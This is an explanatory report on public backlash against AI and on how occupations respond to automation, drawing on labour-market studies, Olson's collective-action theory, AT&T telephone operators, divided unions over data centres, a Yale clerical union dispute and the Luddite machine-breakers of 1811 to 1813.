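# Public backlash against AI and how professions respond to the automation of their work

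## What counts as backlash, and what it means to lose work to a machine

Public backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is widespread hostility to the technology, which people express through opinion polls, purchases, votes and protests. By late 2026 it had become a visible part of politics in several countries. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes temporary halts on building data centres in places including New York State and Thailand, street protests in India, Britain and France, and American students who booed any mention of AI at their graduation. In the most extreme case, activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam.

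People can take part in a backlash against AI without losing work to it. How occupations respond when machines start to do their work is a separate and much older subject, which includes English textile workers in the 1810s and mathematicians in 2026. People arguing about AI often treat the two subjects as one and use words such as "automation" and "replacement" loosely, so this report defines its terms before discussing cases.

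### Ways of losing work to a machine

Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do for pay. Augmentation means a machine helps a person who still does the job. A manufacturer that runs its manuals through a translation program and prints the result has automated translation. A translator who rewrites a first draft from the same program has augmented their own work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sorts its customers' use in this way, by whether they collaborate with the model or delegate to it. In January 2026 it found augmentation in just over half of the conversations in its chat product, while automation dominated the traffic from other companies' software. Whether AI mostly helps or mostly replaces people therefore depends a good deal on which users one counts.

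Augmentation can still reduce employment. If a tool doubles the output of ten translators and customers want the same amount of translation as before, five translators can supply it. If lower prices lead customers to order more than twice as much, the trade needs more than ten. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes this point about demand and also examines payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It was flat or rising where people use AI mostly to complement their own work. The economists call these descriptive facts and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

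Displacement is the loss of work to a machine. It can happen through layoffs, lower pay or jobs that employers never fill.

Layoffs are the form of work loss that gets into the news, but it is hard to tell from them whether a machine has taken over the work. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) mentions Meta, which in May 2026 planned to cut 10 percent of its staff alongside changes meant to improve its "AI workflows", and Oracle, which began cuts that could reach 20,000 to 30,000 people while it spent more on AI data centres. If a company dismisses people to pay for data centres, they have lost their jobs because of AI, but a machine is not necessarily doing their work. The employer's own explanation does not help much, since a firm that blames AI may be disguising ordinary cost-cutting. The clothing retailer H&M did not mention AI when it announced 181 layoffs at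 a Chicago call centre, which leaves open whether it is replacing those workers with software.

Displacement can take the form of lower pay, but it is unclear how common this has been since 2023. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that after 2023 real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in those that used AI heavily, with no detectable loss of jobs. Low earners bore most of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found a change in employment and no appreciable change in base pay. The two studies measure exposure to AI differently and use different samples, and neither is strong enough to outweigh the other.

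The evidence is better for jobs that were never filled, where the people who lose work receive no notice. By June 2026, employment of the youngest workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of the gap to reduced hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports the same pattern of few layoffs and less hiring, though the interviewees were speaking to their supplier. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the shortfall in white-collar jobs, so a graduate who gets no offer cannot tell whether AI played any part.

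Deskilling is a change that lets less trained and cheaper workers do what once took long training. People still do the work, but the training loses its value. Library cataloguing, for example, was an esoteric skill until librarians codified it into rules and the work passed to clerical staff. *The system of professions*, a review of a sociology book with the same title, describes this history from the book's chapter on librarians.

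A worker can also keep the same job and pay but lose what made the work worthwhile, a loss that employment and wage figures don't measure. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used the term "janitorial work" for this kind of job, in which software does most of the thinking while a person checks it and takes the blame when it fails.

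### Why a profession has defences that other workers lack

Cataloguers belonged to a profession, and it did not save that part of their work, but professions do start with advantages. The usual description of a profession goes back to 1934, when the English writers Carr-Saunders and Wilson described organised experts who apply specialised knowledge to particular cases. These experts train for a long time, pass an entrance examination and follow a code of ethics. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, give medicine, law, academia and the clergy as the archetypes and compare them to medieval craft guilds.

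In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott thought that this description left out the main thing, competition for work. His central idea is jurisdiction, a profession's recognised claim that a kind of work belongs to its members, as diagnosing disease belongs to doctors. The claim may be complete or subordinate to another group's, and neighbouring occupations constantly dispute it. Psychotherapists, for instance, took the treatment of personal problems away from the clergy. Abbott reserves the word "profession" for occupations whose knowledge is abstract enough to apply to new problems, because only they can claim new work when they lose the old.

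This gives professions several means of defence. A profession that runs its own schools and examinations has some control over how many people enter. Its association has members, money and a spokesman before any threat appears. Some professions also have occupational licensing, a legal rule that only qualified, registered people may do certain work, so a company selling a machine for that work has to change the law or find a way round it. And since clients can rarely judge expert work themselves, they tend to listen when experts warn that a machine does it badly. The call-centre workers in Chicago had little of this protection. No law reserves answering customers' calls for qualified people, and no examination limits whom or what an employer can replace them with.

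Sociologists have long disagreed about whether these defences serve the public. One school held that licences and ethics codes exist because clients must trust people whose work they cannot check. Abbott recounts how later writers reversed this argument. Jeffrey Berlant argued that even medicine's ethics codes, which earlier scholars had attributed to altruism, helped to build an economic monopoly. The same rule can both protect clients and support a monopoly, so a profession's claim that a machine endangers patients needs evidence about patients, as does a company's reply that the rule only protects incomes.

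The defences also have gaps. They developed against rival occupations, and a technology company can take over the work without competing as an occupation would. *The system of professions* gives the example of Google, which took over a large part of information retrieval from librarians. Some professions also have no licence to protect them. Anyone may prove a theorem, for example, even though academic mathematicians train for as long as doctors do.

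### Backlash and organised resistance

Organised resistance is joint action by members of a threatened occupation to stop a technology, slow it or set terms for its use. Organised resistance and public backlash can each occur without the other.

In early 2024, residents of Peculiar, Missouri, learned of a plan for a $1.5 billion data centre about which they had heard very little. They campaigned against it, and in October the town's Board of Aldermen voted to remove data centres from the permitted land uses, which ended the project. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI, includes the case. The residents were defending their town, and their success did not depend on a threat to any occupation. By contrast, in 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American Pacific coast bargained with shipping employers over machines that replaced handling cargo by hand, without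 any wave of public feeling against cranes or containers.

Workers can also be discontented without resisting. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry, writes that American workers are turning against AI and saying so more openly, and argues that it has mostly made them miserable instead of replacing them. Even if this account is right, many people can individually dislike a tool at work and keep using it.

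### Several objections under one word

Narayanan says the backlash combines "many different kinds of anxieties" into one general opposition. Lichtenberg's account of the interview lists fear of losing work, distrust of powerful technology companies, anger at the influence of billionaires, worry about environmental costs and unease about social effects. Younger people also worry about not knowing what skills will still be worth learning.

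One person may hold most of these objections at once. In *working for ai*, Dixon (2025), a sociologist with mixed opinions of the technology, objects that AI companies need vast amounts of personal data, that they trained their models on copyrighted books, some from piracy websites, and that the promise of no net job losses may be wrong. The objection about the books concerns consent, because a company trained a model on people's work without permission or payment. That is a different grievance from losing a job, even when the same illustrator or novelist has both.

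The objections need to be kept separate because different things would satisfy them. A licence fee could settle an illustrator's complaint about consent but still leave the illustrator without commissions. A data centre with its own clean power supply would answer a complaint about the local grid but wouldn't help a programmer who is losing work. Objections about performance also differ from objections of principle. The objection that a machine does the work badly or unsafely should fade as the machine improves, whereas a principled objection remains even if the machine does the work better and more cheaply. People who hold a principled objection often argue about performance because that argument is easier to win, so the difference becomes clear only once the machine does the work well.

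Luccioni and LaCroix take a harsher view of the mixture. They point to protest posters that show everything from killer robots to figures on chatbots' water use, and argue that because "AI" doesn't refer to any one thing, anger at it becomes a moral panic, meaning outrage out of proportion to the harm. They say this helps AI companies by making their products look more powerful than they are. Their point about vagueness is fair, and it is a reason to distrust any poll that asks only whether people like AI. The charge of panic is harder to sustain, because someone who resents a data centre, a scraped novel and a cancelled graduate scheme may have three clear complaints against the same few companies. Whether the anger is excessive depends on how large each harm is.

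People in different occupations also encounter AI in different forms. Narayanan observes that a programmer can work with it back and forth, asking it to find a bug and testing the answer, whereas an artist sees a prompt turn into a finished picture without the creative process. The programmer's experience is closer to augmentation and the artist's is closer to automation, which helps explain why the two groups disagree about AI.

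### What AI could do in late 2026

By late 2026 AI models could write and test software, draft and edit text, compose music, make images and answer customers. They increasingly worked as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Physical work is harder to automate, mainly because of cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that language models or robots are able to do about 80 percent of American job tasks, measured by working time, but that robots are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 percent of tasks. AI does work with text, code and numbers most cheaply, and people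 with long educations do a large part of that work. This reverses the expectation of Frey and Osborne, who in 2017 judged low-paid jobs that need little education to be most at risk and thought work requiring creative and social intelligence would be harder to automate. Broady and colleagues now count writing, editing, programming and sales among the exposed occupations.

Exposure to AI does not necessarily lead to job losses. Broady and colleagues found that employment and wages both grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI was most applicable, although most AI agents came later. Narayanan expects the work of checking and supervising to grow. Evidence from Anthropic gives this some support, as Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Narayanan also expects that in law, when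 one side produces work faster, the other will have to match it. People in an occupation may therefore have to choose their response before anyone knows how much work they will lose.

### What a threatened group can do

The possible responses are few, and they recur across two centuries:

- breaking the machines or threatening their owners, as English textile workers did from 1811;
- bargaining with employers over the pace of change or over compensation, which means payment, job guarantees or a share of the gains for those who lose;
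- legal exclusion, through a licence or a statute that reserves the work for people;
- appealing to the public to refuse what the machine makes, or to vote against it;
- adopting the tool and doing the job with it;
- exit, by retiring, retraining or claiming new work, as some library schools have done by teaching the design of software interfaces;
- doing nothing.

A group can try several of these responses at once, and its members need not agree on them. A union may bargain with employers while also lobbying for a statute. Adoption is harder to combine with the other responses, because each member who gets ahead by using the tool makes it harder for the rest to refuse it together.

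## Why some threatened groups organise and others do not

Bargaining, lobbying and machine-breaking require many people to act together, whereas a person can adopt a tool or leave a trade alone. A threatened group's response therefore depends partly on whether its members can organise, and even a group facing heavy losses may be unable to.

The usual explanation comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to pursue it, because each benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake overcome this problem more often than large groups whose members each have a little. New machines tend to create both kinds of group, with opposing interests, because a few people each lose a lot while many people each gain a little.

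### A worked example

Suppose a machine takes over a trade and its 10,000 workers each lose $30,000 a year, a combined loss of $300 million. Suppose also that the product becomes cheaper and its 100 million buyers each save $10 a year, a combined gain of $1 billion. In this invented example, the country as a whole gains $700 million a year, but the 10,000 workers are much worse off.

If the workers put in $1,000 each, they have $10 million for lawyers, advertising and lobbying. If that money raises the chance of a ban on the machine by 20 percentage points, the campaign is worth $60 million to them, a fifth of the $300 million they have at stake and six times what it costs. Each buyer has only $10 at stake. Most people value an hour spent writing to a legislator at more than that, and most buyers would never hear of the proposal. The buyers could match the workers' fund with ten cents each,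 but nobody can cheaply collect ten cents from 100 million people. So the workers lobby and the buyers do not, although the buyers together have more than three times as much at stake.

By the same arithmetic, a purely selfish worker would not contribute. One worker's $1,000 is a ten-thousandth of the fund and raises the chance of a ban by 0.002 percentage points, which is worth 60 cents to that worker. Olson concluded that groups of this size usually need compulsory dues, or some benefit that only members get, such as insurance. Trades with a union that already collects dues therefore have an advantage over trades that have to solve this problem while their members are losing their incomes.

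Compensation could make everyone better off. If each buyer gave up $3 of the $10, the resulting $300 million would cover the workers' losses and leave every buyer $7 ahead. Governments and companies seldom arrange this, partly because the promise is hard to enforce. The workers have to stop resisting first and collect the money over the following years, when the machines are running and the workers have dispersed. By then nobody needs their consent, and a later legislature or a new owner can stop paying. Workers who foresee this have good reason to prefer a ban.

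It is also hard to decide who should get the money. Some of the 10,000 would have quit anyway, and some will find better jobs. People who would have entered the trade in five years have also lost something, but they are not on any list. The Pacific dockworkers who bargained over machines in 1960 had a register of the trade's members, which removed much of this difficulty.

The example leaves out the company that sells the machine. If it keeps $1 of every $10 that buyers would have saved, it has $100 million a year at stake and can lobby for it alone. AI companies and large employers that expect to save on wages are in this position. A threatened occupation may therefore face a well-organised opponent even when most of the people who gain do nothing.

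### What changes when the threatened group is large

If the machine instead threatened 10 million workers and buyers still saved only $10 each, workers would lose $300 billion of income while buyers saved $1 billion. For a fair comparison, buyers' savings have to grow in proportion to the number of workers threatened.

| | 10,000 workers | 10 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per worker | $30,000 | $30,000 |
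| Total loss | $300 million | $300 billion |
| Gain for each of 100 million buyers | $10 | $10,000 |
| Total gain | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Payment per buyer that would cover the loss | $3 | $3,000 |

Workers now find it harder to organise by occupation. Each contribution is only a ten-millionth of the fund, and the workers belong to dozens of occupations with thousands of employers, so no existing union covers them all. However, they have less need of a lobby, because ten million people would cast about one in fifteen of the votes in an American presidential election, and voting takes little effort. Many buyers would also have lost income themselves or live with someone who had. But people who each gain $10,000 notice it and have a reason to defend it. Compensation now requires a large tax of $3,000 a buyer, instead of a few dollars that a government could add to a price, and parties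 would fight elections over it.

Workers are therefore more likely to organise resistance when the threat is to one small trade, while a threat to much of the workforce is more likely to cause public backlash.

Economists have modelled both situations. In *Monopoly Rights* (1999), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott describe an economy in which a coalition in each industry controls the labour that the existing method needs, and can make it costly for anyone to introduce a better one. They calculate that abolishing such arrangements could roughly triple output without any extra labour or capital. Their model was built to explain why some countries are poor, so this figure shouldn't be read as an estimate of what any real union costs. In *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull describe an economy in which people vote on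 whether to allow new technology. Each person spends their youth learning one technology and loses the value of that skill if a better one replaces it. When enough voters have old skills to protect, they keep the new technology out and the economy stagnates.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that resistance becomes political because, in an open market, the cheaper method wins even if the people it harms object. They therefore have to turn to means outside the market: laws, guild rules or, in the Luddites' case, riots.

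These models mostly take the coalition for granted. Parente and Prescott assume that it exists, and Krusell and Ríos-Rull need only voters. To predict which real groups will organise, one has to look at their circumstances. Four conditions seem to help:

- The group controls a bottleneck, so that a stoppage by a few people halts something that many others need.
- It already has a union or association, with dues and officers.
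- Its members share an employer, or a few employers, who can sign an agreement.
- Its skills are of little use elsewhere, so that leaving the trade is costly.

### Telephone operators

American telephone operators met several of the conditions on this list but still put up little organised resistance to the machine that replaced them.

In 1920 even a telephone call to a neighbour went through an operator, who connected it by hand at a switchboard. Most operators worked for AT&T, the largest employer in the United States. They had shown that they could organise. In April 1919 about 8,000 of them struck across New England, cut off most telephone service there and won higher pay within a week. A second strike in 1923 failed, and their union declined.

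By then AT&T had begun to install mechanical switches and dial telephones, which let callers connect local calls themselves. Its engineers had projected that the equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines what happened to women who worked as telephone operators when AT&T switched to dial. AT&T converted its network city by city, so the study could compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. The conversion dates come from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. The main sample has 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operators made up about 2 percent of the female workforce in 1920, similar to the share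 of cashiers or customer service workers in the American workforce today.

Following individual women was harder, because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees posted on a genealogy website to link 16,253 operators in the 1920 census to their 1930 records, and 11,220 in the 1930 census to their 1940 records. They compared operators in cities that had converted with operators in cities that had not, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, the women whose cities had converted were less likely to be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

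Younger women who entered the labour market afterwards did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists and secretaries or took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell as other jobs absorbed them, although wage records from the period are thin. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so it depended on demand from other employers.

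The losses therefore fell on the women already working as telephone operators, who were few, shared an employer and had much to lose. Their working conditions suggest several reasons why they did not resist more, although Feigenbaum and Gross did not set out to study resistance.

One reason is that many operators did not expect to stay. AT&T recorded turnover of up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, if the company hired nobody, 60 of every 100 operators would remain after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three. Preparing an exchange to switch to dial usually took two to three years. The company still had to staff the switchboard until the switch, but it could fill the gaps with recruits who knew the job would soon end. A woman who planned to leave within two years had much less at stake than the $30,000 a year in the worked example, and she had other office work to go to. The loss was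 real for older operators who had made a career of the job, but they were a minority.

The gradual conversion to dial telephones also divided the operators, because in any one year most of them were not about to lose their jobs. About a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last exchange converted in 1978.

*Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022), by the same two economists, attributes much of this slow pace to AT&T itself rather than to a victory by the workers. Operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so the company had to change those parts too before it could do without the operators.

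Control of a bottleneck gives workers lasting power only if the new machine also has to pass through it. Dockworkers could refuse to handle containers at the ports where ships brought them in. Elevator operators had an even better bottleneck, but a strike could not keep push-button elevators out. In September 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in New York went on strike, and people could not get to their offices in tall buildings. Push-button elevators already existed, and the strike gave owners another reason to install them. The economist James Bessen later examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

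### Programmers

Software engineers are highly paid and know more than most people about the technology that threatens them. They have mainly responded by adopting it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 of them in 2025. Some 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, although more distrusted the accuracy of the output (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent). About 64 percent did not think AI threatened their job, but the survey took place before agents that work for hours on their own became common, so opinion about jobs may have changed a lot since.

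Programmers meet few of the conditions for organising. Few programmers in the United States belong to a union, and no law requires them to have a licence. They work for thousands of employers in every industry and can move between them. Many also own shares in technology companies, so they stand to gain if AI succeeds. They also compete with one another, and a programmer who refuses to use AI soon looks slow beside a colleague who uses it.

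The losses have also fallen on the people least able to lead a campaign. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the youngest workers have lost work in highly exposed professions, including software engineering, while employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations stayed stable up to September 2025. The pattern held when they left out technology companies, so a slump in that industry alone does not explain it. Young workers who were losing work often had no workplace to organise in, and the senior engineers with the contacts and job security to start a union were, on this evidence, not yet losing theirs.

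Some programmers have still organised. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, interviews JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, two organisers who have written a book about the movement. The movement began with political campaigns and later turned to unions, and it has included strikes at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter and at *The New York Times*. Where unions exist, AI has become one demand among several. At a rally in May 2026, members of the newspaper's union asked for stronger protection against AI, cheaper health care, guaranteed hybrid working and higher pay. Olson's account would predict this, since a union that people joined for other reasons can take up AI with little extra effort.

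### A divided labour movement

*Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) finds that unions in the United States have largely not taken a stand against AI. The main reason is that AI gives work to some union members while it threatens the work of others. Residents who oppose data centres in their own towns have been far more visible than unions.

Building workers are the clearest gainers. In July 2026 spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential building. Without data centres, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have fallen nearly 8 percent from a year earlier. This construction has made a large difference to electricians and plumbers, who often earn good hourly pay but can't count on steady work. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical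 Workers, whose members build data centres in Northern Virginia, has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

Concentrated gains can make a group as active as concentrated losses do. Construction unions, for example, have been prominent in fighting state and national proposals to halt data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and an agreement in April covering the construction of a data-centre campus in Michigan. Their claim that data centres provide jobs is well supported for now, but only for construction jobs, which end when the data centre is finished.

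Other unions instead support pausing data-centre construction until federal safeguards exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to do this in March 2026. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists National Nurses United, the Association of Flight Attendants and the American Association of University Professors among the bill's supporters. None of these represents the trades that build data centres.

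The disagreement became public in August. Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the electricians' Local 26, argued in *The New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should accept the data centres that make these services possible. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in *The Guardian* that unions must jointly oppose data centres because of the technology they support. Both were defending their own members. More data centres mean more hours for electricians, while Turner's union represents office workers, whose tasks AI can already do.

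Partnerships with AI companies have divided unions in another way. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders presented legislation for a national halt on data centres, but said the union does not support a halt. The university professors' association, which is affiliated with the AFT, supports one. A union that joins such a partnership may gain some influence over how schools use AI. Arria reports that union leaders who embrace AI have met opposition from ordinary members.

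Mills Rodrigo regards the split as a missed opportunity, since seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area. It is a missed opportunity for office workers, but a construction union that campaigned against data centres would give up its members' best source of work to protect people in other unions, who have offered nothing in return. Mills Rodrigo adds that many workers' savings now depend on AI companies' share prices, so even members whose jobs are at risk have some reason to want the industry to do well.

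### Why unfilled posts are hard to organise against

When a factory closes, the workers know when they will lose their jobs, who else will lose theirs and which employer to blame. People who would have been hired if an employer had kept filling vacancies have no workmates or union to turn to.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026) estimates how many white-collar jobs the United States is missing. The report is from the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. As Irwin and Brown summarise it, the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4 percent) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute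 the missing jobs to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and AI is not the only possible cause. Another of the researchers' figures points to AI more directly. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. The drop is small, and other differences between industries could explain it, but it is what one would expect if AI were doing the routine work that beginners used to do.

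*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that among new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. These losses are substantial, but a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop now has a shop worker's employer and complaints, and so has little reason to join a campaign about software.

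The workers who remain are easier to organise, and a dispute at Yale University shows how a union can try to organise them. Local 34 of the union UNITE HERE represents Yale's clerical and technical staff. Its *Artificial University* uses the term "passive automation" for what happens when an employer has AI do more administrative work and does not replace people who quit or retire. Yale committed $150 million to AI in 2024 and gave its staff a chatbot platform called Clarity. One fundraising employee, Tamera Sternberger, used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. Her managers now produce almost all of that writing with AI, and she organises events instead, which includes moving equipment into rooms.

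Deminne (2026), in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, reports that the union's membership rose for years to 4,112 in April 2025 and then fell sharply. The union now gives its membership as 3,933, a drop of 179, or about 4 percent. The drop fits the union's account but does not prove it, because Yale also paused hiring in the summer of 2025 while preparing for a higher federal tax on its endowment. A hiring pause would shrink the staff with or without AI. In the union's March 2025 survey, 719 of 2,455 respondents, or 29 percent, said that their department used AI or automation, but the question did not ask whether anyone had lost a post because of it. Stronger evidence would be a record of the vacancies that Yale left open and of who or what does that work now.

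Yale says that using AI is voluntary, but staff described compulsory training sessions and repeated pressure from managers. The union also quotes a Yale job advertisement that asks for someone who already works with the university's AI platforms, which makes it hard for workers to treat that skill as optional.

Local 34 was able to respond because it had most of what the unemployed graduates lack. Its members share a single employer, and they have an established union and a contract under negotiation. The union says a 2022 agreement also entitles it to 90 days' notice before Yale introduces technology that could substantially change its members' work. It says Yale gave no such notice and has filed a formal complaint, which may go to arbitration. In October 2026 it marched with two other Yale unions under the slogan "We Can't Keep Up", and one member told the rally that she now does work that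 three people used to do. The union was presenting the loss of posts as a problem of workload, which current staff feel every day, so it did not have to find the people Yale never hired.

A union that waits also loses members, because every unfilled post means one fewer person who would have paid dues and might have gone on strike. Yet contracts often deal with layoffs instead. AFT's *AI Toolkit* (2026) recommends 2026 agreements to the union's negotiators, including one at Eastern Illinois University that bars the university from eliminating union posts through layoffs, or reducing anyone's appointment level, as a direct result of using generative AI. The university also gave a general assurance that AI would support its employees' expertise and not replace it, but a union would find that harder to enforce. The ban on layoffs does not cover a post left empty after a lecturer retires. To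 prevent that kind of loss, a union would have to bargain over how many posts the employer must keep filled.

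## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1830s

English textile workers in 1811 could not openly file a complaint under a contract or threaten to strike, as a union like the one at Yale can, because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made it a crime for workers to join together for higher pay. Some of them broke machines instead, in the name of an invented leader called General Ludd. People who expect opposition to AI to fail often cite these Luddites as a precedent. The Luddites' choice of which machines to break and which to leave alone mostly doesn't fit the modern meaning of "Luddite" as someone who fears new technology.

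### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were workers in three regions, and their complaints differed by region. In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire they were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-worked machine called a stocking frame. The machine was about two centuries old, and the knitters depended on it for a living. Most rented their frames from the hosiers who employed them. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, lists what they wanted in early 1811: fair prices for their work, jobs only for men who had served an apprenticeship, payment in cash instead of goods, and an end to "cut-ups", poor-quality stockings made on larger frames.

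In their first action, in February 1811, knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, disabled knitting frames without breaking them. They took out the jack-wires and left them in churches, to be held until employers behaved better. The employers did not give in, and on the night of 11 March a crowd destroyed about 60 frames. By the autumn the main target was the new wide frame, which let hosiers replace men with lower-paid women. On 10 November one attacker was shot dead at a hosier's house in Bulwell, but the others forced their way in, smashed every wide frame and left the standard frames alone. Attackers later broke some standard frames too, where the employer had cut rates or used women. The knitters therefore chose which frames to break by how employers used them, and they were partly defending men's claim to the work.

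The Yorkshire Luddites were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy shears. They broke shearing frames, which did the cutting by machine and threatened to end the craft. In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the power loom, but the attacks there overlapped with food riots and radical politics. In April 1812, a crowd of spinners, carters and coal miners rioted over food at Macclesfield, then broke looms at a steam-powered factory the next day.

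Workers in all these trades had first sought help from the law. In 1809 Parliament repealed the rule that woollen manufacturers could hire only people who had served an apprenticeship, and a sixteenth-century ban on gig mills, machines that raised the surface of the cloth. Weavers had petitioned for help, once with a reported 130,000 signatures, but got little. In the 1770s the knitters had asked for a law on wages and apprentices, and when the bill failed, they destroyed about 300 frames belonging to a hosier who had given evidence against them. An apprenticeship rule limits who may do the work, much as a professional licence does, so these workers had lost or failed to win the kind of legal protection that doctors and lawyers later relied on.

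### Troops, the 1812 Act and the hangings

In Nottingham, officials and leading hosiers set up a £2,000 fund to reward informers. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, Home Secretary Richard Ryder told the Commons in February 1812 that nearly 1,000 frames had been broken. By one count from that year, the British trade had almost 30,000 frames, so the knitters had destroyed about one in thirty. Ryder also said that the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham by 9 December 1811, more than any earlier local disturbance had required.

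*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) gives a much larger figure, 12,000 troops, and compares it with the smaller force Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. But the 12,000 were spread across all the disturbed counties, and by 1812 Wellington's army was several times larger than his 1808 force.

Ryder proposed to make frame-breaking punishable by death instead of 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Opponents replied that nobody had yet been prosecuted under the existing law, so nobody could know that it had failed. The difficulty was finding witnesses, who would be even less willing to speak if a neighbour might hang. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* gives the vote on the second reading as 94 to 17 in favour.

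The poet Lord Byron made his first speech in the House of Lords against the bill on 27 February. He had just been in Nottinghamshire, where he heard that Luddites had broken forty frames the evening before he left. In Hansard's report, he told the Lords that only "absolute want" could have driven once honest and industrious people to such acts, and that convicting a starving man under this law would take "Twelve Butchers for a Jury". He also complained that the new frames made inferior cloth, fit only for export. But he did not oppose the machines in principle. He thought wide frames might have done workers no harm while trade was good, and he blamed the distress on 18 years of war. The Lords voted 32 to 17 against adjourning the debate.

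According to Hansard, the Lords narrowed the offence in committee so that damaging a frame counted only if the person meant to destroy it or make it useless. The *Frame Breaking Act* became law on 20 March 1812 and was due to expire two years later. It covered only machinery for making hosiery and lace, so it did not protect the shearing frames of Yorkshire or the power looms of Lancashire. Also in March 1812, a court in Nottingham sentenced seven frame-breakers to transportation under the older law, so convictions were evidently possible without the new Act.

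The worst violence was in Yorkshire. In April 1812 soldiers and Luddites exchanged fire at William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, and began raiding houses for weapons. In January 1813 a special court at York hanged 17 men: three for Horsfall's murder, five for the attack on Rawfolds and nine for robberies. They were convicted under other laws because the new Act did not apply. Courts at Lancaster and Chester had already hanged ten people in June 1812, several of them for food riots. Counting all 27 as Luddites hanged for breaking machines therefore overstates the total.

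### Hobsbawm's reading: bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", a way to pressure employers when unions were weak or illegal. Earlier historians had often described it as a blind and hopeless reaction to progress. Workers had used the tactic throughout the eighteenth century, often against old machines or other property, such as haystacks and finished cloth. Coal miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise.

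In an 1814 letter, Nottingham's town clerk explained why breaking frames suited the knitters. Knitters were on strike against one firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, so the firm suffered as soon as they stopped work. Most other firms had control over their workers because they owned the frames and rented them out. The clerk thought destroying frames was probably the most effective way to put pressure on those firms.

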